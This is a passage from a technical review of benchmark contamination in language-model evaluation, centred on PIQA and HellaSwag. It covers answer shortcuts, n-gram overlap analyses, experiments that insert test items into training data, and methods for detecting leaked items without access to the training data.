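The supposed shortcuts did not raise scores either. When given the question, the ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 86% on PIQA items with shortcuts and 92% on the rest. On HellaSwag, the averages were 74% and 79%. Removing the shortcut items from all 12 benchmarks left the ranking of the models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of items at random did. Writing errors may therefore be a more serious problem than shortcuts when comparing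 models.

HellaSwag probably contains real shortcuts, given how different its right and wrong endings are. For PIQA, it isn't yet clear from the evidence how much of the 77.1% comes from physical knowledge and how much from annotators' habits. Language errors don't resolve this, because Gemma 3 12B did better both on PIQA items with errors in the wrong solution and on items with errors in the correct one. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that these are often the same items.

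### Why contamination is an unlikely explanation

A model that had memorised the test could also recognise the right answer without the question. Chizhov and colleagues argue that memorisation is not the main cause of their HellaSwag results, first because many of the unchanged answers are wrong. Memorised labels would make a model repeat right answers, but Pythia repeated wrong ones more often than right ones.

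HellaSwag's training items resemble some of its development items, so a model that had learned from the training set might recognize the closest matches. For their second argument, Chizhov and colleagues measured how close each development item was to its near-duplicates. This closeness did not differ significantly between items where a model kept its answer and items where it changed its answer, whether or not the model's training data was public.

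Neither argument rules out memory on the items that models get right. The repeated wrong answers show only that something other than memory affects the items that models get wrong, and the distances don't show whether the development items were in the training data. Memory could also help on HellaSwag in a less obvious way. Its correct how-to endings are real text from WikiHow, so a model may choose them because it was trained on the original articles, even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

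Two other results support Chizhov and colleagues' conclusion. Gopher scored 73.2% on PIQA without the goal, even though its developers had removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test sets. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested directly whether four models had memorized the answers. One of the four was LLaMA-2 70B, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag without the questions. They restored the question but left the options blank, omitted them, or replaced all four with the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter of the answer could beat guessing. Across three benchmarks, a model beat guessing only once, and barely. The test would not detect a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter.

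### What HellaSwag is still good for

Chizhov and colleagues recommend against using HellaSwag in its current state to measure commonsense reasoning, but they concede that it still has some value for engineering. A benchmark can lack construct validity and still distinguish between models. HellaSwag, for example, has high signal-to-noise ratios. A developer who wants an early sign that a training run is going well may not care whether the score reflects common sense or the ability to recognize fluent English.

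The distinction matters when the developer uses the score to choose training text. Text that resembles WikiHow could raise a model's HellaSwag score by making the real endings more probable, whether or not the model sees the question. Running the options-only test on both candidate models would show how much of the gain depends on reading the question.

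## Test items in training data and their effect on scores

Anyone can download PIQA's development items with their labels, and developers train language models on trillions of words of web text, so some of the items have very likely ended up in that text. How much this raises a score depends on the form in which the items appear, how many copies there are and when they appear in training.

### How items get into training data

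Test items enter training data most directly through a copy of the dataset. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, for items from seven benchmarks. One document contained a whole school science question about storing ice in colonial America, with its four answer options.

Material from test items can also enter training data through the web pages the items were based on, which come from instructables.com for PIQA and WikiHow for HellaSwag. Developers may still train on these pages after deleting every copy of both benchmarks. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) searched 55 billion tokens of FineWeb, a related collection, for runs of 13 words from benchmark items. Only 2% to 3% of the items had a match, mostly on source pages such as WikiHow rather than in answer keys.

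Benchmarks also include public training items, which developers may add to the data they use to teach a model to follow instructions. *Task Contamination* (2023) found examples of test tasks in the instruction data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. These examples are not the test items themselves, but some closely resemble them. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in every benchmark they used. PIQA's training set contains the question "how do you close a cabinet?" twice, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". If such a pair were split between the training and development sets, a model trained on the first item would have seen a near-copy of the second.

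Training data can also contain reworded test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and text written by other models. A filter that deletes only exact copies misses all of these, as well as translations.

The evidence is mixed on how much training on reworded test questions raises scores. Bordt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points after such training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) mixed paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and both models still scored at chance on the original questions. Bordt and colleagues suggest that small models make less use of related text, but 8 billion parameters is not far below 13 billion, so the way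 the text was mixed in probably matters too.

### Seeing the text without the answer

Training data can contain text from a test item without the correct answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues found this when they checked GPT-3's training data in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). On three reading tests, more than 90% of the items matched something in the data. In every match they inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the question and answer. The evaluator gives the model the passage anyway, so having seen it in training helps little.

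Contamination is harder to define on PIQA. The public copy of the test set lists each goal with both solutions and no label, so training on it makes both solutions more probable without favoring either. A how-to page describes the method that works but not the incorrect solution that an annotator later invented. If the annotator kept the page's wording, training on the page can raise a model's score under cloze scoring by making the correct solution more probable.

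*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose question alone appears online from items that appear with their answer. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B scored 7.3 points higher on items that appeared with their answer than on uncontaminated items, and 6.2 points higher on all contaminated items together. Having the answer online seems to add little to the score, which suggests that contaminated items differ from uncontaminated ones in some other way.

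### How overlap analysis works

Most developers look for contamination by searching their training data for runs of words from the test. Brown and colleagues set the pattern with GPT-3:

1. Put the items and the training documents in lowercase, remove the punctuation and split the text into words.
2. Choose a run length, n. For GPT-3 it depended on how long a benchmark's shortest items were, with a minimum of 8 words and a maximum of 13. PIQA's items are short, so its n was 8.
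3. Flag every item that shares a run of n words with any training document. The remaining items are the clean subset.
4. Compare the model's score on the clean subset with its score on the whole benchmark. If the clean score is lower, contamination may have inflated the whole score.

In an invented example, the correct answer to a test item is "To keep brown sugar soft, put a slice of bread in the jar." A page about cookies in the training data includes the advice "to stop them drying out, put a slice of bread in the jar". The two share a run of eight words, so a search for shared runs of n words flags the item when n is 8 but not when n is 9. Another page includes the tip that brown sugar won't harden if you store it with some bread. The search misses this page, even though it contains the answer, because it shares no long run of words with the item.

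No choice of n, the number of consecutive tokens that must match, avoids both false matches and missed contamination. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens and found that the longer runs missed many items on which models did unusually well. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that the right length depends on the benchmark, since some benchmarks consist of sentences with fewer than eight words.

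*Llama 2* (2023) points out that most of an item's words can match training text even if the model never saw the whole item, because the matching pieces may be scattered across many documents. Meta therefore repeated its matching analysis with minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens.

### What developers found for PIQA

PIQA has stood out in these analyses from the start. On most benchmarks, GPT-3 scored about the same on the clean items as on the full set. On PIQA, the search for overlap with training data flagged 526 of the 1,838 development items, or 29%. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the flagged items and 79.3% on the clean ones, for 82.3% overall. The gap between the flagged and clean scores is about six standard errors, too large to be chance.

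Brown and colleagues found text in GPT-3's training data that matched PIQA test items. The text could not have been copied from the benchmark, because OpenAI had assembled the data before PIQA came out, but they traced some of the matches to web pages that PIQA's annotators had used. They had tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining was too expensive. They suspected that the matching items were simply easier than the rest but could not prove it, so they marked the PIQA score with an asterisk.

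Google used the same method and run lengths for FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports matches for 942 PIQA items, or 51%. FLAN's training data was almost five times the size of GPT-3's, and a larger collection contains more matches, including accidental ones. Both the goal and the solution had a match in only 93 items, or 5%. If those were the only items whose answers the model could have recalled from training, memory raised its score by about one percentage point at most.

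FLAN's contamination table can't show how much contamination changed the PIQA score, because its "accuracy" column is not the usual share of correct choices. It lists 23.7% on all the PIQA items and 23.3% on the clean subset, although guessing gives 50% and the paper's main results put FLAN at 80.9%. The table's caption warns of slight differences because the analysis used a single prompt template, but the PIQA figure is 57 points below the main result. HellaSwag's figure is also far too low, at 28.5% against 56.4% in the main results.

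*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the largest estimate. Meta counted an item as contaminated if enough of it matched the training data in runs of eight tokens, rather than flagging it for a single match. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest statistically significant gap between scores on the whole benchmark and on its clean subset, which it calls the estimated performance gain. For PIQA, 55% of the items counted as contaminated, and the estimated gain was about 8 points. HellaSwag's gain was about 14 points. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, 52% of the items counted as contaminated, with almost no effect on the score.

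Llama 3's estimate looks far worse than GPT-3's, but much of the difference comes from the share of items flagged. If f is that share, then

whole score − clean score = f × (flagged score − clean score)

The last row below follows from this formula.

| PIQA | GPT-3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items flagged | 29% | 55% |
| Whole score minus clean score | 3.0 points | about 8 points |
| Flagged score minus clean score | 10.6 points | about 14.5 points |

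In both cases, the model did much better on the items that resembled its training text. The Llama 3 figure is probably too high, because Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest gap.

### Why the gap does not measure inflation

The effect of contamination is the difference between a model's score and the score the same model would have had without the leaked text. The model's score on the clean subset can't substitute for the second score, because that subset consists of different items. Advice that appears on many web pages is likely to match the training data, but it is also likely to be common knowledge, so an item based on it may be easy even for a model that never saw those pages.

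Two invented tests have 100 items each, and the search flags 40 items in each. A model scores 75% on the 60 clean items in both tests.

| | Flagged items, if nothing had leaked | Flagged items, actual | Whole score | Whole minus clean | True inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items leaked | 90% | 90% | 81% | 6 points | 0 |
| Hard items leaked | 60% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 6 points |

In the first test, the overlap analysis raises a false alarm. In the second, it misses six points of real inflation.

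Brown and colleagues had some evidence that memorization did not cause GPT-3's drop in PIQA score on the clean subset. A GPT-3 model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. If memorization were the cause, the smaller model's drop should have been much smaller, because it has far less capacity to memorize. The argument is good but not decisive, since a model with about 7 billion parameters can still memorize a good deal.

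In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the error in estimates of what a model would have scored if no test items had leaked into its training data. They used two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from the Hubble project. Both were trained on the same 500 billion tokens of web text, but one version's training data also contained test items, including some from PIQA. The version trained without them shows the true score. The researchers built simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of which had leaked, and then tried to recover that score.

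When the leaked PIQA items were easy, the uncorrected score was exactly right, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. Correcting it by giving less weight to items that looked memorized introduced an error of 3.1 points. When the leaked items were hard, the uncorrected score was off by 15.9 points, and the same correction reduced the error only to 12.9 points.

The researchers also tested the threshold rule behind Llama 3's estimate. When easy items had leaked but scores were not inflated, the rule's estimate was off by 10.8 points on PIQA. In most simulations, the rule flagged about 60% of the items when only 30% had leaked. These figures resemble Llama 3's results for PIQA, but the comparison is loose because the simulation flagged items by how confidently the model predicted their text, which tends to pick out easy items more strongly than a search for matching words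 would.

### Inserting test items on purpose

To measure how much leaked test items raise a model's score, researchers can choose at random which items to include in the training data. The leaked items are then no easier than the others on average, so any difference in score beyond chance comes from the leak.

Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu and added items from HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, Social IQa and three other tests. Each inserted text was a question followed by its correct answer, word for word as in the later evaluation. The researchers scattered the items at random through the training text, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times. They kept another 10,000 items out of training for comparison. (The PIQA items came from its training set, which makes no difference here, because these models had no other use for it.)

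The models in the table below were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule recommends for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The scores are averages over all seven benchmarks.

| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
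| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of each test item in the training data raised the 774-million-parameter model's score from 49.2% to 64.8%. Bordt and colleagues infer that even one copy could add about 3 points for that model, though 10,000 items would then make up only 0.003% of its training text. With 144 copies, the smallest model scored 96.5% on questions it could otherwise barely answer.

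Test items in the training data raise scores more for larger models and less when the training data contains more other text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each item added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest model's. Twelve copies added 18 points for the smallest model when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but had no measurable effect when it trained on 15 times the recommended amount.

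The figures from the Hubble models are for PIQA alone. The table below uses the simulated tests described above, with the leaked items chosen at random. The last column shows the error divided among the 30% of items that leaked.

| Copies of each leaked PIQA item | Error in the test score | Approximate gain on a leaked item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 points | 3 points |
| 16 | 3.0 points | 10 points |
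| 64 or 256 | 5.3 points | 18 points |

The first row is little more than noise. The last row is close to the largest gain a leak can produce, because the model already scored about 80% on PIQA and could gain only about 20 points more. A score that high leaves little room for gains from either leaked items or real improvement.

The Hubble models also did no better on PIQA items left out of their training data. They learned the few thousand items scattered through pretraining, but not the task. Fine-tuning on PIQA's training set, as in 2020, is different because the model then trains on little else.

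### How models forget test items

Bordt and colleagues attribute the weaker effect in longer training runs to forgetting. They trained the 124-million-parameter model on the recommended amount of text, then on the same amount again with the test items inserted, and then on clean text. The model still scored higher on every group of inserted items after the recommended amount of clean text, but the advantage had disappeared after five times that amount, even for items repeated 144 times.

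Forgetting required new text. When the model instead kept rereading the same 100 million tokens, part of its advantage on the inserted items remained.

One cause is weight decay, a standard setting in training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. What the model learned at step t₁ is still present at step t₂ in proportion to

(1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁)

where γ is the learning rate (assumed constant here) and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, only 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot test items even faster than this, because later updates also overwrite earlier ones. From published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end, and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

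Researchers tested directly whether OLMo-7B forgets test items it has seen in training. They showed a partly trained copy the items of four benchmarks, including PIQA, four times each, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal training, and after 13% of what remained of the original run, 87% of the gain had disappeared. On PIQA and HellaSwag, about 2 points of the gain remained, which might also have faded with more training.

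Two later results suggest that forgetting is less complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first experiment with the same questions. The effect faded again, but the items with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage after five further portions of text. In the Hubble experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered items from the last quarter better than items spread over the whole run.

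Developers have no reason to expect leaked items to appear early in training, when later text could weaken their effect. Instruction data, for example, comes after pretraining and is followed by little new text. In experiments with a mathematics test, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that later fine-tuning raised the scores of lightly contaminated models and lowered those of heavily contaminated ones.

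Bordt and colleagues inserted only exact copies of test items, and only during pretraining. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best models have. Larger models memorize from fewer copies and may also benefit more from paraphrases.

### What this means for PIQA scores

The insertion experiments make it unlikely that memorization explains most of Llama 3's 8-point gap on PIQA. If it did, it would have had to raise the model's score by about 14.5 points on more than a thousand flagged items. In the Hubble results, a gain that large required between 16 and 64 exact copies of each item in 500 billion training tokens. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many, which would dilute the copies further. Its largest model might have needed fewer copies, but its smallest has 8 billion parameters, like the Hubble model.

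There is little sign of so many copies on the web. Bordt and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text that each test item shared with 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and for PIQA most of these stretches were short.

A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. In the Hubble paper, which reports PIQA scores for several models under one evaluation setup, the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model without inserted items scored 80%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81%, and Pythia 6.9B, trained on only 300 billion tokens, scored 77%. If leaked items accounted for 8 of Llama's points, it would have scored 73% without them, below a smaller model trained on a fiftieth as much text. That is implausible unless the same pages inflated the other models' scores by a similar amount.

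The flagged items are probably easier for the most part, as OpenAI suspected in 2020, and contamination added perhaps a point or two to the published scores of GPT-3 and Llama 3. This estimate is rough because nobody has retrained either model without the matching text. It also depends on whether a physical fact learned from a how-to page counts as contamination.

Newer models are harder to judge than GPT-3, which could not have read PIQA itself. A model trained today may have read the development items and their labels many times. *What Improves During Pretraining?* tested models trained on web text from successive years and found no jump in PIQA scores after the benchmark's release. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models were small and trained on public web data, and commercial developers add other material that they rarely describe. A PIQA score of 96% could come from excellent physical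 knowledge or from the kind of memorization that took a 124-million-parameter model to 96.5%. When the training data is secret, outsiders have to rely on methods that need only the model.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased test items. Contamination raised most scores by similar amounts and rarely changed how the models ranked.

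Memorized test items can make a benchmark worse at separating models. Suppose two models would score 95% and 93% on PIQA without memorization, but both have memorized the same random 60% of the items. Their scores become 98% and 97.2%. The better model's lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, and it comes entirely from the roughly 735 items that neither model has memorized.

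## Detecting contamination without the training data

Searching for overlap requires the training data, which outsiders seldom have. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the developers of the ten language models at the top of a public leaderboard in October 2024 had fully disclosed their training data. Developers can search their own data and publish the result, but readers then have to trust them, and even careful developers make mistakes. For example, a bug left overlapping text in GPT-3's training data.

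Outsiders can instead examine the model for traces of the benchmark items. Some detection methods need the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with public weights, but many commercial services return only generated text, which limits the choice of method.

### Unusually high token probabilities

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it trains on. The average over a whole text is a blunt sign of this, because words such as "the" are easy to predict anywhere. Min-K% Prob, a method from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, uses only the least predictable tokens. Its input is one piece of text, such as a test item:

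1. Record the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest values. Shi and colleagues use 20%.
3. Average those values.
4. Flag the text if the average is above a chosen threshold.

In a made-up example, the two least likely tokens in a ten-token household tip have log-probabilities of −7 and −5 under a model that never saw the tip, which average to a score of −6. If the model then trained on the tip, those values might rise to −3 and −2, for a score of −2.5. A threshold of −4 would separate the two cases.

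Shi and colleagues tested the method by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 27 million more tokens, including 200 CommonsenseQA items, and trying to distinguish these from 200 items they had left out. They report the AUC, the chance that a random leaked item scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Min-K% Prob reached 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 for the plain average over all tokens. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, Min-K% Prob reached only 0.59. Even the 0.80 came under favourable conditions, since the model had been trained on the items very recently. Shi and colleagues did not test PIQA, HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

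Ordinary text usually causes the false alarms, because a model can easily predict a tip that appears on the web in many wordings, even if it has never seen the PIQA item about it. Short texts are also a problem. A PIQA solution averages 21 words, so its score would depend on about five tokens.

The main experiment in the same paper may have involved a similar confusion. It compared old Wikipedia articles, which were probably in the models' training data, with articles about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been. The average AUC was 0.72, and it hardly fell when the researchers paraphrased the articles. Paraphrasing should have lowered the score more if it came only from memorized wording, so the score may partly have reflected the models' lack of information about recent events.

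Fu and colleagues removed such differences by drawing seen and unseen texts from the training and test splits of the same collections. Min-K% Prob did about as well as guessing on the pretraining data of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. When the seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas, the result depended mainly on which area was easier to predict. Detection worked better on some fine-tuning data, where one measure reached an AUC of 0.99 on a medical dataset.

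*Gap-K%* (2026) explains that Min-K%++, a successor to Min-K%, normalises each token's log-probability before averaging. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rates both versions as good at detecting exact copies but weaker on paraphrases.

### Recall of hidden text

A model that has memorized an item may be able to reproduce a part that the tester hides. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) take ten items from a dataset split (such as training or test). For each item, they give the model the dataset's name, the split and the start of the item, and ask for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. In their most accurate version, GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals, and one exact match or two near-exact matches count as evidence that the whole split leaked.

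This version agreed with two human experts in 27 of 28 cases. But the experts judged completions by the same rule, so their agreement mostly shows that GPT-4 can recognize a near-copy. The researchers got better evidence by deliberately training GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, after which it reproduced at least one item from each exactly.

The method gives false alarms when a model can guess the ending. In one of the paper's examples, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it waited at the top". GPT-4 supplies the hidden sentence, "The cat waited at the top", but anyone who knew that the dataset replaces pronouns with nouns could guess it. The method also misses items that the model has read too few times to recite, and safety filters may stop a model from reciting items it does remember. Golchin and Surdeanu did not test PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande or CommonsenseQA.

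Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the first three in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They showed the model a question with its correct answer, hid one wrong option and asked for the missing text, then measured the share of items for which the model reproduced it word for word. They hid a wrong option because a capable model could work out the correct answer without having seen it in training.

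| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 9% | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |

The MMLU rates for the two OpenAI models are suspiciously high. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%.

PIQA's scores of zero are weak evidence that the models had not seen the benchmark. Deng and colleagues first removed items with very similar options. Most PIQA items pair two nearly identical solutions, so this step must have removed much of the benchmark. In the remaining items, the two solutions shared less wording, and the model had to reproduce the hidden one exactly.

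WinoGrande has the opposite problem, because both options normally appear in the sentence. If the visible option in the trophy-and-suitcase puzzle is "suitcase", the hidden one is clearly "trophy". A rate of 12% is therefore not evidence of memorization, and a rate this low suggests that the models often misunderstood the task.

HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written and often odd, so GPT-4's 2% is harder to attribute to guessing. That figure may also understate how much the model has memorized, since recognizing a text is easier than reproducing it.

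Two papers have since applied the same test to newer models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) covers six models on MMLU. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on machine learning and finance questions. Neither gives a rate for PIQA or the other commonsense benchmarks.

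### The order of the items

The methods above do not guarantee a limit on false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does, based on the order of the items in a benchmark's public file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model trained on several copies may assign it a higher probability because it has learned which item follows which.

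The tester joins the items in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles with a higher total + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a five-item benchmark has a total of −410 in its published order, and one of 19 shuffles has a higher total, −409. Then p = (1 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.10. A clean model would produce a result at least this extreme one time in ten, which is too often to count as evidence. If no shuffle had a higher total, p would be 0.05, the lowest possible value with 19 shuffles.

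Very small p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster version. It cuts the file into blocks of neighbouring items, called shards, and shuffles the items only within each shard. This invented example has five shards:

| Shard | Published order | Average of shuffles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −412 | −414 | 2 |
| 2 | −398 | −401 | 3 |
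| 3 | −405 | −406 | 1 |
| 4 | −420 | −424 | 4 |
| 5 | −391 | −391 | 0 |

The differences average 2, with a standard deviation of 1.58. Dividing the average by its standard error gives t = 2 / (1.58 / √5) = 2.83. With five shards, a one-sided t-test gives p = 0.024, which would count as evidence of contamination at the usual 0.05 threshold. Oren and colleagues used 50 shards.

They checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that contained known test sets. With 50 copies of a 1,000-item sample from PIQA, the p-value was practically zero. With a single copy of a HellaSwag sample, it was 0.48, so the contamination went undetected. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

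Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on PIQA. None of the results was significant:

| Model | p-value on PIQA |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.877 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.966 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.959 |
| BioMedLM | 0.619 |

Only the results for the first three models are informative, because GPT-2 XL is older than PIQA and BioMedLM trained only on biomedical papers. The audit used a file of 3,084 items, the size of PIQA's unlabeled test set, so a model could have trained on the development items, which most published scores are based on, and still pass this check. The audit did not include HellaSwag, WinoGrande or CommonsenseQA.

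The guarantee against false alarms fails if the published order is not arbitrary. Numbered items, or related items placed side by side, can make the original order more probable to a model that never saw it. A PIQA file that grouped items written from the same web page would have this problem. Oren and colleagues urge dataset creators to shuffle their files before release and to state that they did.

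The test can also miss leaks that matter. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, for example, randomly scattered test items raised scores sharply but gave the models no published order to learn.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the ordering test, with a strict threshold of 0.001, to several models with about 7 billion parameters. The test flagged XCOPA, a translated commonsense benchmark, for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The Gemma base model passed, which is consistent with a leak during instruction tuning.

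Running many tests produces false alarms. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) ran the ordering test on 14 models and four benchmarks with a significance threshold of 0.05, and identified OLMo-7B as contaminated with TruthfulQA. Even if every model were clean, about three of the 56 tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

### Fresh and reworded items

Another approach is to compare a model's results on the published items with its results on items it cannot have seen. If the two sets are equally difficult, a significantly better result on the published items is evidence of contamination.

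GPT-4o scored 73.4% on *MMLU-CF* (2024), a new set of exam questions, and 88.0% on the original MMLU. The paper attributes the gap to both harder questions and the absence of contamination, but the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

One way to match difficulty is to have people answer both sets, then choose fresh items that they answer as accurately as the original ones. Another is to split one pool of items at random, publish one part and keep the other private. MMLU-CF uses a public validation set and a private test set, and treats a widening gap between the two scores as a sign that the public set is leaking into training data.

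PIQA's hidden test labels would allow a similar check, which compares a model's scores on the development and test items, but developers rarely report both. RoBERTa, which is older than PIQA, scored about two points higher on the development items. For a model that scores around 85%, the standard error of this gap is about one point, so a gap of five points would be suspicious.

Rewording is cheaper than writing new items, and it keeps the difficulty roughly the same because the answer doesn't change. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, use it as follows:

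1. A language model rewords each question.
2. The model under test answers both versions.
3. The tester asks that model whether each of its answers is correct, and records the probability it gives to "Yes" as its confidence.
4. A paired t-test checks whether its confidence is higher, on average, for the original questions.

The test statistic is t = d / (s / √n), where d is the average difference in confidence, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained two models on some questions and held back others. The test gave significant results for the questions used in training and none for those held back.

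They then tested public models on benchmarks that included HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and no benchmark came out clean for every model. This does not mean that the scores were badly inflated. On all 10,042 of HellaSwag's development items, an average difference of half a percentage point in confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would give t = 5, which is highly significant but could leave accuracy unchanged. Clumsy rewording could produce such a difference in a clean model. On WinoGrande, where a small change of wording can flip the answer, it could also make the label wrong. (*WinoWhat* applies a similar comparison to accuracy on WinoGrande.)

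The comparison misses contamination if the model has also trained on reworded versions of the test, because the model could then do equally well on the original and the reworded items. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that models trained on reworded tests matched GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks.

### Markers planted before release

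Dataset creators can make contamination easier to detect later by adding a unique marker to their files. The simplest marker is a canary string, a long random code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes testing whether a model can reproduce the code. A correct guess is practically impossible, since a code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. The test can still give a false positive if the model learned the code from a web page that quotes it without the test items, or a false negative if the model learned the items from a copy that omits the code.

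*DyePack* (2025) marks a test set by adding questions that contain a trigger phrase and labeling them with randomly chosen answers. A model that hasn't trained on the test set can match those answers only by luck, so the tester can calculate the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent markers and ten possible answers to each, such a model would match five or more about 0.04% of the time.

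Nobody can add markers to the copies of PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA that have circulated for years. DyePack's experiments used MMLU-Pro, Big-Bench-Hard and Alpaca, and relied on the fact that existing public benchmarks don't contain its markers.

### The evidence collected in 2024

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) pools the findings available by June 2024 for CONDA, a workshop on data contamination. It summarizes 566 entries from 23 contributors. Some entries came from overlap searches and others from tests of the models themselves.

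The report's entries for PIQA include four text collections (C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama-V2) and two models, GPT-3 and FLAN. The entries for HellaSwag include GPT-3 and GPT-4, and those for WinoGrande include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The report also links HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA to Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use as a source of training text.

These entries are best treated as leads, because the report counts any share above zero as contamination, and Sainz and colleagues warn that results from such different methods are hard to compare. For example, the entry for GPT-3.5 and WinoGrande probably comes from the 9% that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT, a model of the GPT-3.5 family, on a test where the hidden word was visible elsewhere in the prompt. When Deng and colleagues searched C4 and the Pile, they found many words and phrases from PIQA but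 little text with the same meaning as its items.

### How reliable the tests are

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) ran several detection methods on 25 public models, 21 of them instruction-tuned, and concludes that the methods cannot yet consistently verify whether a model has trained on a benchmark. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), only 201 of that study's 335 results (60%) were correct. If a test were right 60% of the time for both clean and contaminated models, a positive result would raise the probability of contamination from 50% to only 60%.

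None of the methods could reliably identify which split of a benchmark a model had trained on. This matters for PIQA because its training items are meant for developers to use. A model trained only on those items could get the same contamination result as one also trained on the development items, which are used to score models.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* distinguishes two ways a contamination audit can fail. An audit is invalid if the clean texts differ in content from the suspect ones, as old and new Wikipedia articles do, and adding more items does not help. It is underpowered if it uses too few items to detect the leak.

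Researchers also can't verify a detector's results on commercial models, since only the developers know what was in the training data. They can verify results on models they have deliberately trained on benchmark questions, but these tests usually involve small models or short training runs. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) adds that researchers often validate their detectors on older benchmarks than the ones developers now use to promote new models.

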